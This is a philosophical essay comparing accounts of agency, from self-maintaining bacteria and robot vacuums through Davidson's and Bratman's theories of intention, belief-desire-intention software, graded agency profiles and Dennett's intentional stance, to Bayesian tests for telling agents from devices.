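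The 2025 paper keeps the three conditions and adds an account of how agents could arise from ordinary physics. Barandiaran begins by comparing two ways of moving millions of people to another country. A whispered word carrying about a billionth of a joule can set them travelling, while pushing their bodies there would take between 10⁹ and 10¹⁵ joules. This disproportion alone does not identify an agent, because a spark can start a forest fire. On Barandiaran's account, the travellers differ because their own organisation selects which small events to amplify, and does so in pursuit of a goal.

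### Why most robots don't qualify

A typical robot has a body that holds together and moves as a unit, but this is not enough to make it an agent, since a clock has such a body too. The robot's designer decides what counts as good performance, and Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that a system which only optimises a function somebody else has fixed should not serve as a model of agency. For the robot to be an agent, they argue, it must "benefit" or "suffer" from what it does in a way that matters for its continued activity. They add in a footnote that robots depend on people for both their design and their continued existence.

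However, a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger when its battery runs low seems to meet a literal reading of the definition. The robot needs battery power to move, and it has to move to the charger to recharge. Each process would run down without the other, and the robot changes its behavior in a way that keeps both going.

Barandiaran and colleagues could exclude it with a further condition, which they give in a footnote. The regulation must come from the system as a whole, not from a central controller that follows a fixed norm whatever the state of the rest of the system. A controller that applies a rule such as "return to the charger at 15%" seems to be of that kind. But animal reflexes also operate more or less independently of the rest of the body, and Barandiaran and colleagues list the status of reflexes among their unsolved problems.

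This affects even their best example, the bacterium in their table. That bacterium follows a chemical gradient in a way that depends on its metabolism, but bacteria can also follow gradients using sensors that work independently of metabolism. Such a bacterium may swim towards a chemical it can't use. Barandiaran and Moreno argue that adapting to the environment requires a regulatory subsystem partly decoupled from the rest of the organism. This is compatible with the footnote only if the subsystem remains sensitive to how the whole organism is doing. The difference between a bacterium and a self-charging vacuum cleaner may then lie in how closely the regulator is tied to what it regulates.

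An artificial system could still be an agent, because Barandiaran and colleagues allow the network to consist of brain activity, social habits or loops of sensing and moving, as well as chemical reactions. A later computer simulation tested this with a simple robot that tends to repeat patterns of sensing and moving it has performed before. Each pattern strengthens with repetition and weakens with disuse, so it can sustain itself much as a habit does. The analysis concluded that some of these patterns qualify as autonomous individuals and can adapt to changes in the environment in ways that help them persist.

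If that is right, the candidate for agency is the habit, not the robot. This result is strange, but it follows from defining an individual by its interdependent processes rather than its casing. The simulation shows that the definition can apply outside chemistry, but it is weaker evidence that whatever meets the definition is an agent in any sense people already cared about.

### Other places to draw the line

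Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno's version of minimal agency stays closer to chemistry. They define a minimal autonomous agent as a chemical system that actively controls the conditions at its own boundary in order to maintain itself. Pumping ions across a membrane is enough, even if the system never swims. This definition is very easy to meet in one respect, since it requires no visible behavior, but it is otherwise stricter than that of Barandiaran and colleagues, who criticise Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno for tying autonomy to metabolism and would accept a self-sustaining habit as its basis.

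Burge (2009), in *Primitive agency and natural norms*, also extends agency to single-celled organisms, but he approaches it from the philosophy of mind. He objects to accounts that make beliefs and intentions necessary for action. He defines primitive agency as functioning, coordinated behavior by the whole organism that comes from its "central behavioral capacities". A paramecium acts when it eats, because it turns its whole body so that its mouth faces the food. Proteins passing through its membrane don't count as action, and presumably Burge would say the same about pumping ions.

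Burge also excludes coughing, sneezing and shivering, which he regards as the work of peripheral systems. But shivering seems to meet all three of Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions, because it comes from the animal's own body and helps keep the animal alive by warming it. Burge's verdict matches ordinary usage better, since we don't normally think of shivering as something we do.

The weak point in Burge's account is the idea of a central capacity. Pollon (2019), in *Agency in the Natural World*, asks what it could mean biologically. Burge suggests that in larger animals it corresponds roughly to control by the central nervous system, but the brain also controls shivering, coughing and sneezing. A single-celled organism has no nervous system, and the obvious substitute is the cell's nucleus, which helps regulate nearly everything the cell does. If we count only direct control, the nucleus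 governs reproduction but not swimming, which depends mainly on the cell's membrane and internal skeleton. Pollon concludes that no part of the organism separates Burge's actions from his non-actions, and that his account is compatible with any evidence. This is a serious criticism, although Burge presents his description as a guide drawn from examples, not as a definition.

Pollon proposes that basic agency consists in moving towards the best overall place to be. The freshwater alga *Chlamydomonas* and the water flea *Daphnia* use several kinds of sensory information to find a position that balances competing needs, rather than simply responding to one stimulus with one fixed movement. A biologist can test for this, but not for "central capacity". However, an organism that never changes its location, such as a tree, can't be an agent in this sense, no matter how well it directs its growth.

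A more permissive view is that adaptive, goal-directed behavior is enough, whatever produces it. Fulda defends a version of this for bacteria. He describes agency as the capacity to respond to affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that an environment presents to an organism. Bacteria have this capacity without cognition. Fulda thinks they are too adaptive to be mere machines but lack the open-ended responsiveness to reasons found in thinking agents.

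We can apply the functional approach without knowing how a system maintains itself. It also lets us say that a salmon swimming upstream is acting, whether or not the journey is good for the salmon. The drawback is that it may also count a guided missile as an agent, since the missile adjusts its course whenever its target turns. If bacteria differ from machines by being "too adaptive", then a sufficiently adaptive machine would be classed with the bacteria. Someone who wants to exclude that machine must appeal to where its goals come from, which is the question that self-maintenance was meant to answer.

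### Is self-maintenance a feature of life and not of agency?

Suppose two robots search collapsed buildings for survivors. They have the same sensors and program, and they make the same decisions. One repairs its own worn parts and finds its own power, while technicians maintain the other. It seems more natural to say that either both are agents or neither is, and that they differ in how they stay in working order. If agency required self-maintenance, the first robot could be an agent and the second could not, even while they were doing exactly the same thing.

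A defender can reply that the second robot's goals belong to its makers, and that nothing that happens in the rubble is good or bad for the robot itself. This reply has some force, but it assumes that only self-maintenance can give a system goals of its own, and many animals suggest otherwise. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, and a Pacific salmon dies after spawning. If anything an animal does is purposeful, these acts are, yet they destroy the animal. Natural selection explains them because they helped the animal's relatives or offspring survive. Burge's account can accommodate the salmon because, as Pollon reports, Burge understands biological function as survival for mating, not survival alone.

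Much of human life also does not directly serve the body's survival. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, gives the examples of writing a book, watching a film and voting. She suggests attributing such actions to the person, understood as a higher-level system of mental processes with its own goals. Barandiaran and colleagues similarly allow that behavior may maintain habits or psychological stability instead of biological survival. This lets the definition cover such actions but makes it much less informative. A hunger striker who starves to death could count as maintaining a political identity. If we can always find something that an action maintains, saying that agents maintain themselves rules out little.

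The final definition also has trouble with failed actions. Suppose a bacterium swims up a gradient of a poison that its sensors can't distinguish from sugar. We want to say that it acted and failed, and the normativity condition was supposed to let us say so. But the definition counts a change as adaptive only if it helps maintain the system, and swimming toward poison does harm. Taken literally, the definition implies that the bacterium was not acting. Tomczyk raises a related difficulty, that it is hard to tell a movement that is adaptive in principle but inaccurate from a malfunction.

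The obvious fix is to say that the movement is of a kind that usually helps, or that its mechanism exists because it helped in the past. In the second version, the norm comes from a history of selection or learning, not just from what keeps the system going now. A machine could also have such a history if trial and error had shaped its behavior.

Barandiaran and colleagues deny that they are simply defining life. They say life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. Tomczyk supports them with the case of a person who works so closely with a computer that the two form a single system, which she argues can meet the three conditions even though it is not alive as a whole. However, she accepts that it meets them because of its living part, so it is not a case of agency without life. She suggests that a wholly artificial system that met the conditions would be functionally indistinguishable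 from a living organism, though not alive in the biological sense. This largely concedes the objection, because the definition would still require the organisation of life, though not its chemistry.

The three conditions are more persuasive than the theory behind them. We can reasonably require that an agent's boundary, activity and goals belong to it in some sense, and self-maintenance explains very well how they can belong to a bacterium. But the bee and the salmon are evidence that a system can have its own goals in other ways.

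## What do stronger kinds of agency add?

A salmon swimming upstream has a goal, but many philosophers have built their accounts of agency around creatures that can also have reasons for what they do. In one view, which comes from Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, intentional action is the basic case and all other action depends on it. To act intentionally is, at least typically, to act for a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* calls this the standard conception.

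Suppose you come home at night and turn on the light, which alerts a burglar. You turned on the light intentionally, because you wanted to see. You alerted the burglar unintentionally, since you didn't know anyone was there, but it is still something you did, because you did it by turning on the light. If a muscle spasm had thrown your arm against the switch, you would have done neither. On this view, it follows that a creature incapable of intentional action can't act at all, even unintentionally.

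The standard theory adds that an action is intentional when the right mental states cause it in the right way. In Davidson's early version, these states are a desire for some end and a belief that the action will achieve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Action* gives the example of Larry, who goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. Larry also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus sells it. Either desire would justify the trip, but he doesn't go for the soda. Davidson argued that only causation can explain this difference, because only the desire for a haircut made Larry go.

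Some opponents reply that we can tell the two apart without mentioning causes. Larry would have gone even if Gus had sold no soda, and he would have stayed at home if he had not needed a haircut. But we would still want to know what makes those claims true, and causation is the obvious answer.

### The climber

Davidson also raised the best-known problem for this theory. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would do it. This desire and belief unnerve him so much that his grip loosens. They would justify letting go, and they cause him to let go, but it is something that happens to him, not something he does intentionally.

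One proposed repair is to require that an intention be the immediate cause of the movement. This excludes the climber's case, because he never decided to let go. But suppose he does form the intention, and it unnerves him so much that he loosens his grip. The condition seems to exclude this case too, because his nervousness comes between the intention and the movement. But nerve signals come between intention and movement in every ordinary action, so a defender of the condition has to explain why they are harmless when nervousness is not.

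A better repair requires the movement to be sensitive to what the situation calls for. A climber who was letting go deliberately would open his hand differently if the rope were sticky, and would do something else if he noticed that a safety latch still tied the other man to him. The unnerved climber's hand would open in the same way regardless. Deliberate release is a closed loop because feedback can change it, whereas the slip is an open one. Harry Frankfurt similarly thought that an agent must guide a movement while it is happening. But a snap of the fingers is over before its results could change it, so the condition has to cover how the agent prepares a movement as well as how it unfolds. The condition still identifies what has gone wrong in the climber's case. He has the belief and the desire but lacks control over his hand, whereas even a bacterium has some control over its swimming.

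The causal chain can also go wrong after the agent moves. In another of Davidson's examples, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man fired intentionally and got the death he wanted, but he did not kill the victim intentionally. Requiring events to roughly follow the agent's plan deals with this case. Philosophers have not agreed on a general solution, and Davidson came to think that the theory gave only necessary conditions for agency.

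The theory is also very demanding. Davidson thought that only creatures with language could have the relevant beliefs and desires, which would exclude all nonhuman animals. Even people often act without deliberating, as when they drive a familiar route or improvise jazz. Defenders of the theory answer that the mental states need not be conscious, and that these routines usually serve a larger intention, such as getting home. The encyclopedia's entry *Agency* sets out a less demanding view, on which the theory describes one central kind of agency and leaves room for simpler kinds. That seems the most reasonable reading, because the climber's case doesn't rule out that bacteria act.

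### Settling matters in advance

A person can want clean teeth for months, and know that this means going to the dentist, but never go because they haven't formed an intention to. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman argues that an intention is more than a combination of desires and beliefs. He calls people "planning creatures", who often settle on a plan well before acting, sometimes when another option looks equally attractive.

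Imagine someone with one vacation a year who can't choose between Poughkeepsie and Daytona Beach. They eventually decide on Daytona Beach, although they still think the two are equally good. The decision settles the matter, so they can stop thinking about it. It also coordinates what they do next, because they now have to book a hotel and decide how long to stay. In the terms of Bratman's *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), a plan raises problems about means and filters the solutions. A cheap flight to Poughkeepsie or a dinner invitation at home that week no longer interests them.

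This works only if the plan is fairly stable. There is no point in booking a hotel if you expect to change your mind tomorrow. Plans also have to be consistent with one another, and a person who intends an end has to intend the necessary means. Desires don't have to meet these requirements, so you can sensibly want to be in both towns in the same week, even though you can't sensibly plan to be.

The agent in the tiger problem has no intentions of this kind. It recalculates the best action from its belief state at each step, and loses nothing by doing so because the model ignores the time and effort of calculating. Bratman's account is about creatures who have limited time to think and must coordinate with other people.

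Some philosophers doubt that an intention is a separate state. Someone making an omelet decides to make it, checks the ingredients, buys milk, melts the butter and breaks the eggs. It seems arbitrary to say where the intending stops and the doing starts, and Sergio Tenenbaum argues that the same rational requirements apply throughout. He may be right, but the decision limits what the agent does later whether it is a separate state or the first phase of a long action. The definition of minimal agency does not require such a limit.

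### Reflecting on one's own reasons

In a 1971 article, Frankfurt argued that persons differ from other agents in caring about their own motives. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to be free of that desire. Frankfurt called a desire about another desire "second-order". People "identify" with a desire when they want to have it and want it to move them to act.

J. David Velleman thought this revealed a flaw in the standard theory. If people can disown any of the desires and beliefs that move them, he argued, then behavior caused by those states does not amount to the person acting. He looked for a motive that no agent could disown, and proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Bratman focused instead on policies about which desires to treat as reasons. The smoker might have a policy of giving cravings no weight, which could last for years and still be open to revision.

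Alfred Mele replied that no desire could play the part of the agent, because agents deliberate and decide, and desires do neither. He also thought that people who act on motives they disown still take part in the action, though in a defective way. This is convincing, because a reluctant smoker who lights a cigarette has still lit it. The ability to reflect is therefore necessary only for a more demanding kind of agency, not for agency in general.

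Stronger kinds of agency make a large difference to how we treat an agent. Ferrero (2022), in *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Agency*, gives the example of a dog chasing you. The dog may have reasons, but it is not aware of them as reasons, so there is no point in asking it to justify itself, whereas a person who chases you owes you an explanation. Ferrero also distinguishes a weak sense of "intentional", which means little more than goal-directed, from a strong sense, which involves understanding goals as goals, making plans and exchanging reasons. The dog's chase is intentional only in the weak sense.

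### Weak and strong agents in computer science

Computer scientists have drawn a similar distinction. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents: Theory and Practice*, describe a weak notion of agency, which requires four properties:

- autonomy: the system works without direct intervention by people or other systems, and has some control over its actions and internal state;
- social ability: it communicates with other agents, and possibly with people;
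- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes;
- proactiveness: it takes the initiative in pursuing goals, and does not only respond to events.

Their stronger notion adds mental states such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. They say an agent needs at least one state that carries information, such as a belief, and one that guides action, such as a desire. This is close to Davidson's pairing.

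The parallel with philosophy is loose. A system has stronger agency in their sense if its builders implement it using mental concepts or merely think about it in those terms, and the second condition is very easy to meet. The weak notion also isn't always less demanding than minimal agency. It requires the system to communicate, which a robot vacuum cleaner working alone may not do, but it doesn't require the system's goals to be its own.

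### One pass through a belief-desire-intention program

Some programs do implement these states. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes a design with separate data structures for beliefs, desires and intentions. Rao and Georgeff credit Bratman with the idea that intentions have a role distinct from that of beliefs and desires. Their main example is OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport. It ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once, including one for each arriving aircraft and a "sequencer" that worked out the landing order.

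The system needs beliefs because no single observation is enough. It receives wind readings only from some aircraft, at some places and times, so it has to store what it has learned. It needs desires because it has several objectives that may conflict, such as landing two particular flights a minute apart and landing as many aircraft as possible.

Intentions help a system act when conditions change while it is still calculating what to do or carrying out its decision. If it reconsidered everything after each change, it might never act. For example, if a wind reading arrived every ten seconds and a full calculation took thirty, a system that started again at each reading would never finish. But a system that never reconsidered would keep following plans that could no longer work. Rao and Georgeff propose storing the chosen course of action as an intention and reconsidering it only after significant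 changes.

To see how the program runs, suppose the sequencer has just given an aircraft a landing time of 19:00, and at its present speed the aircraft would arrive three minutes early. One pass through the aircraft agent's loop could go like this:

1. The program reads its queue of recent events, finds the new landing time and lists the plans that its beliefs about the situation allow. It could slow the aircraft down, lengthen its route or make it circle.
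2. It compares these options and selects slowing down, which uses the least fuel.
3. It adds this plan to its intentions.
4. It carries out the step that is due now, by issuing an instruction to reduce speed.
5. It adds anything that has happened in the meantime, such as a new wind report, to the queue.
6. It drops any desires and intentions that it has achieved or that have become impossible, and then begins again.

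The intention to slow down carries over to the next pass, so the program does not have to choose between the three plans again. The designer decides how firmly it keeps an intention. A "blindly committed" agent keeps its intentions by rejecting any new belief or desire that conflicts with them. A "single-minded" agent gives up an intention when its beliefs change in a way that requires it, and an "open-minded" one also does so when its desires change. The OASIS sequencer was single-minded. If the wind changed but the aircraft could still meet their landing times, it kept the existing order, whereas under classical decision theory it would have had to recalculate the whole sequence.

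These data structures have some of the functions that Bratman assigned to intentions, since they settle a question and resist reconsideration. That is a better reason to call them intentions than the name of a variable. The program can drop a desire that it has satisfied or can't satisfy, but it has nothing like reflection, so it can't evaluate whether landing aircraft is worth doing.

OASIS has a version of planning, but it also lacks what was supposed to be the least demanding kind of agency. It fails Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for minimal agency because it does not maintain itself and its objectives come from the airport.

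### A ladder of three levels

This is awkward for anyone who wants to arrange the kinds of agency in order. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports on a symposium at which the philosopher Jeff Sebo proposed three levels:

- minimal agency: goal-directed behavior, interaction with an environment and adaptive autonomy;
- intentional agency: all of this, together with beliefs, desires and intentions;
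- rational agency: all of this, together with the ability to reflect on one's beliefs and desires and revise them in the light of reasons.

Sebo thought the higher levels were more closely connected with moral status and responsibility. He advised asking which capacities matter for the question at hand rather than whether an AI system is "really" an agent.

Ferrero further asks whether each level of any such ladder simply adds to the one below or also transforms it. If each level only adds, human hunger is the same state as a dog's hunger, with reflection on top. If reason transforms the levels below it, human hunger is a different kind of state from the start, because a person can decide whether to treat it as a reason to eat.

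On either view, anything on a higher rung should also meet the requirements of the lower ones. That seems true of animals, which could feed themselves and avoid danger before they evolved the ability to plan, but engineers can build capacities in any order. OASIS might still qualify for Sebo's lowest rung, since he does not require self-maintenance, but then the ladder stays cumulative only because that rung is less demanding than the one Barandiaran and colleagues describe.

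### A profile of separate dimensions

The alternative is to treat agency as a set of dimensions and to score a system on each. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes five:

- goal-directedness: at the minimum, the system seeks certain states and maintains them despite disturbance; at a high level, it chooses actions by calculating the value of their likely outcomes;
- autonomy: at the minimum, it starts its own behavior; at a high level, it also relies on what it has learned more than on what its designer or its genes supplied;
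- efficacy: it affects the world without anyone else's help;
- planning: it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, using a learned sensitivity to what will be useful later;
- intentionality: it has beliefs, and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them.

Dung holds that a system with no goals scores zero on every dimension, because its independence and plans would have no goal to serve. Otherwise, the dimensions can vary separately.

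Dung takes efficacy and planning from Chan and colleagues, who list underspecification, directness of impact, goal-directedness and long-term planning. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) uses these four features to explain which risks are new. A chatbot often does harm through a person who acts on its output, for example by running malicious code it has written. A more agentic system can hack a website itself. Bent sets minimum requirements for being an agent and grades the systems that meet them on environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal complexity and temporal coherence.

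In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose measuring agency separately from intelligence, along three dimensions: preference rigidity (how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks), independent operation (how far it can proceed without asking for guidance), and goal persistence (how far it keeps pursuing a goal when its first attempts fail). They suggest measuring each dimension from a language model's internal activity and adjusting it with a "slider", but they have not yet tested whether this works. A single score for agency could not express the settings they recommend, which are little independence but a lot of persistence for a system that runs critical infrastructure, and more independence for a research assistant.

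### A bacterium, a chess program and a person

Three cases show how much the choice between a ladder and a profile matters: a bacterium that swims towards food, a chess program and an ordinary adult. The chess program learned by playing against itself. It runs only when a user enters a move, and it displays its reply for the user to play on a board. The table scores each case on Dung's criteria, with 0 for none, 1 for a minimal amount and 2 for a high level.

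| Dimension | Bacterium | Chess program | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Autonomy | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Efficacy | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Planning | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Intentionality | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The bacterium moves and feeds without help, but it does not plan. The program compares the outcomes of possible moves, so it scores high on goal-directedness. It scores lower than the human on planning because it plans no further than the end of the game.

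On Dung's account, one system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. The human therefore has more agency than either the bacterium or the program. The bacterium and the program can't be ranked, because each scores higher than the other on at least one dimension. Adding up the scores would rank them, but the result would depend on an arbitrary choice of weights. With equal weights, the bacterium scores 4 and the program 3, but if goal-directedness and planning count double, the program scores 6 and the bacterium 5.

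Sebo's ladder doesn't clearly rank the same pair either. The bacterium is on the lowest rung. The program represents the board and prefers some outcomes to others, which looks like a simple form of intentional agency and would put it above the bacterium. But it does nothing until someone enters a move, so it may lack the autonomy that the lowest rung requires, in which case it could be off the ladder.

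Even humans don't always rank first under Dung's rule. Dung accepts that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, lack efficacy, although they score highly on everything else. The rule therefore doesn't let us say that they have more agency than a bacterium. This is hard to accept, which suggests that efficacy measures how much an agent is in a position to do, not how much of an agent it is, though it is still important for judging risk.

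The other lists produce different results. Chan and colleagues intended theirs only for algorithmic systems, presumably because one of its items, underspecification, presupposes that operators or designers have given the system a goal, and nobody gave the bacterium one. On Boddy and Joseph's list, the chess program might score higher than the human on preference rigidity, since it pursues the same goal in every game and people change their minds. Yet Sebo's highest level partly consists of the ability to change one's mind for good reasons. Boddy and Joseph are trying to prevent people from losing control of AI systems, and a system with rigid preferences is harder to control, so rigidity belongs on their list even if it has no place in an account of what makes human agency special.

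Every score in the table also depends on the first row, because a system without goals scores zero throughout. Following Dennett, Dung counts a system as having goals in the minimal sense if attributing goals to it helps us predict, understand or control its behavior. A chess program passes this test, but a pocket calculator fails because there is no state it keeps seeking or maintaining.

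## Is agency in the system or in the way we describe it?

Dung's test for whether a system has a goal is whether attributing one helps us predict the system. This test comes from Daniel Dennett. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we work out its behavior from what it is made of, what acts on it and the laws of physics. A cook takes this stance when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, we ignore the materials and assume that the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, we can no longer rely on that prediction and have to return to the physical stance.

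When we take the intentional stance toward something, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and we predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. In a typical chess position, many moves are legal but perhaps only half a dozen are any good, so assuming that the opponent wants to win rules out most of the legal moves. This method works equally well on a person and a computer, and it requires no knowledge of neurons or circuits.

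Dennett claims that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being reliably predictable when treated as having them. Applied to agency, this means that a system is an agent if treating it as one predicts its behavior well. A thermostat just barely qualifies. Dennett grants it about half a dozen beliefs, but these are hardly about heat, since the same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Engineers could give it an eye that spots people shivering, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition would make the device harder to use for anything else, and make it more reasonable to say that it has beliefs about the warmth of the room. Dennett sees no point in this process at which real belief suddenly begins.

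### Wanting to roll downhill

One objection is that this excludes nothing, since we can attribute beliefs and desires even to a lectern. In Dennett's example, the lectern believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there, so the rational thing for it to do is stay put, which it does. We could likewise say that a rock on a hillside wants to reach the bottom. Dennett replies that these attributions gain us nothing, because we already knew what the lectern would do and made up its beliefs and desires to fit.

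AI researchers have met the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where they try to infer the reward behind observed behavior. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, every policy is optimal if the reward is zero everywhere. A policy's value is its expected total reward, so a chess master and someone moving pieces at random would both be following policies with value zero.

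A zero reward is only the extreme case. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* describes a large set of rewards that fit the same policy, and proposes choosing one that makes the observed policy better than the alternatives by the widest margin. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that we can sometimes recover the reward, apart from an added constant, by watching the system in sufficiently different environments. Their result applies to systems that favor better actions without always taking the best one. It therefore assumes that the system is pursuing a reward, so we can't use it to find out whether a rock is pursuing one.

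In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, but nothing about its insides. They prove that every such system behaves optimally for some combination of goal and beliefs. If its behavior involves no randomness, there is even a combination for which no other behavior would be optimal. In that combination, the system believes that any departure from what it actually does would permanently ruin its chances of reaching its goal. For example, we could say that a clock ticks because it believes this about missing a single tick. So even complete knowledge of a system's behavior can't rule out that it has a goal.

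Whether behaviour counts as rational also depends on the limits we assume the agent has. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), the same researchers adapt the puzzle of an absent-minded driver who must leave a motorway at the second exit but has no memory, and so never knows how many exits have gone by. For a driver without memory, the uniquely best policy is to turn off with probability ½ at every exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time. If we assume that the driver could have remembered, that policy is not the uniquely best way to reach any goal.

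McGregor and colleagues concede that their framework doesn't rank attributions, and they suspect that a tailor-made belief, like the one attributed to the clock, would rarely if ever help explain a real agent. Ruling out the lectern as an agent requires a way to compare explanations.

### Goal or mechanism?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) treats "it pursues a goal" and "it responds mechanically to its inputs" as rival explanations of the same behavior, and calls a system an agent or a device depending on which explanation does better. A falling stone is a device, because Newton's laws directly explain its parabolic path, while saying that it wants to reach the ground leaves that path unexplained. The thermostat is close to a tie, since "if it's too cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the room near the set temperature". AlphaGo, the program that plays the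 board game Go, has a network that can choose strong moves without searching ahead. Describing the network as a device would take a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is a much shorter description.

To make this exact, they use Bayes' rule. If the two explanations are equally probable at the start, then

P(agent | behavior) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the probability of the observed behavior averaged over all the goals an agent might have, and M_d is its probability averaged over all the devices the system might be.

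They tried this in a small grid world with walls and four colored balloons, in which a triangle moves up, down, left or right. An agent's goal is to reach one of the balloons. A device has a fixed tendency for each situation, defined by the triangle's last move and whatever is directly ahead.

Suppose, for example, that the triangle reaches the red balloon in six moves by the only quickest route around the walls. Red is one of four possible goals, which contributes a factor of ¼. The method also allows for agents that make mistakes by averaging over every error rate ε from 0 to 1, and the average of (1 − ε)⁶ is 1/7. If the other balloons lie elsewhere, they add almost nothing, so M_g is about ¼ × 1/7 = 1/28. Now suppose that each move came in a situation the triangle had not met before. Nothing then favors any of the four possible moves, so each has a probability of ¼ and M_d is (¼)⁶ = 1/4,096.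 The probability that the triangle is an agent is about 99.3%, because a single goal accounts for all six moves, while the device explanation needs a separate assumption for each.

Orseau and colleagues report results for longer paths as the negative natural logarithm of each probability. A lower score is better, and a one-point difference changes the probability by a factor of about 2.7.

| What the triangle did | Score as device | Score as agent | Better explanation |
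|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92% probable) |

The blue balloon is hard to reach, so even a clumsy route there is better explained with a goal than without one. Random movement is hard to explain either way.

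For one more path, the verdict depends on which kinds of agent the observer considers. The triangle heads for one balloon, then changes course and goes to the green one. It scores 64.5 as a device and 92.1 as an agent with a fixed goal, and the lower score makes it look like a device. But when Orseau and colleagues allow for agents that change their goals, the agent score for the same path falls to 30.3, and the triangle is overwhelmingly likely to be an agent.

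The observer's computing power matters too. If computing time is ignored, a device description can contain a planning program and a goal, so it never needs to be much longer than the agent description. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing descriptions for the computing time they use. But their scheme doesn't count the time agents spend planning, so everything might then look like an agent, and they suggest a heavier penalty on complicated goals to compensate. Both adjustments are sensible, but they depend on the observer's judgment.

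McGregor and colleagues doubt that observers can, even in principle, tell agents from non-agents in this way. Their proof shows that the result depends heavily on the observer's initial probabilities, but it doesn't show that the comparison fails. A goal made to fit every move is as complicated as the moves themselves, so it starts with a low probability and loses to a simple mechanism.

### Four choices about a thermostat

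*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* generalizes this, arguing that we can judge whether something is an agent only relative to a reference frame, a set of four choices made beforehand. These correspond to the three biological conditions, except that adaptation and having a goal are separate choices.

What a heater's thermostat does depends on where someone draws its boundary, as with the software that buys household supplies. If the thermostat is only the sensor and the switch, it closes a circuit. If it includes the heater, it gives off heat. If it includes the whole room, the temperature is one of its internal states and the weather is its environment. In software too, moving the boundary by a few layers of a neural network can change which policy is optimal.

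To decide whether a thermostat is the source of its action or is driven by the room, the paper relies on a causal definition of agents by Kenton and colleagues, who say that what the definition identifies as an agent depends on the variables in the model. Rovelli (2020), in *Agency in Physics*, gives a simple illustration. A gas gets hotter when something compresses it, whether a person pushes a piston or the wind drives air down a mountain. Someone who studies only the gas can call the person or the wind the agent, because they are ignoring whatever made the person push or the wind blow. In the same way, someone studying the air in a room can treat the thermostat as the place where the heating starts, while a repairer follows the causes further back, through the switch and the sensor to the air.

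Behavior alone does not settle which goals we should attribute to a system. The thermostat seems to have the goal of keeping the room at 20°C, but the paper notes that we could say the same of a broken thermostat stuck at 20°, and that we could credit a rock with the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. Dismissing such goals takes a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or for ones that help with prediction.

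The last condition is adaptation. The thermostat's output changes when its input changes, so it is adaptive if any such change counts, but not if only a change in its policy counts, as Miehling and colleagues require. The paper concludes that since each condition depends on a choice, agency does too.

The paper describes this argument as purely philosophical and leaves a proof and an exact definition of a frame to later work. The argument has a gap. It shows that *many* systems are adaptive in one frame and not in another, and that in *some* cases the source of an action depends on the variables. A person, for example, could still meet every condition in every frame that anyone would seriously use. So a verdict can require a frame and still be the same in every such frame. The paper also shows that choices are involved, but not that they are arbitrary, as it claims.

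Formal work covers parts of the claim. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) builds on a test of when we can consistently interpret a system's internal states as beliefs. If a state stands for a certain belief, a new input must move the system to a state that stands for the belief Bayes' rule would produce. The paper extends the test to goals and rational action. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) comes closer to defining a frame. An observer first declares what counts as outside, the scale of description, the time horizons and how the system maintains itself. Something is then an agent at that scale if it can stay within safe limits, keeps behaving like a single object and can affect what is outside. This definition makes the observer's choices explicit but assumes them from the start, so it does not prove that every definition of agency needs them.

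### Who chooses the first frame?

Barandiaran and colleagues object that boundaries drawn by observers lead to a regress, and the same objection may also apply to frames. If nothing is an agent until somebody chooses a frame for it, whoever chooses the frame needs one too, and somebody must choose that. Besides, bacteria were swimming toward food long before anybody existed to take a stance toward them.

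The regress refutes the idea that observers *make* things into agents, but it is a much weaker objection to the idea that agency is a relation between a system and a frame. A train has a certain speed relative to a passing car whether or not anyone measures it. Likewise, the triangle's six moves have a probability of 99.3% under the assumptions above, even if nobody calculates it, and bacteria were predictable as food-seekers before anyone existed to predict them.

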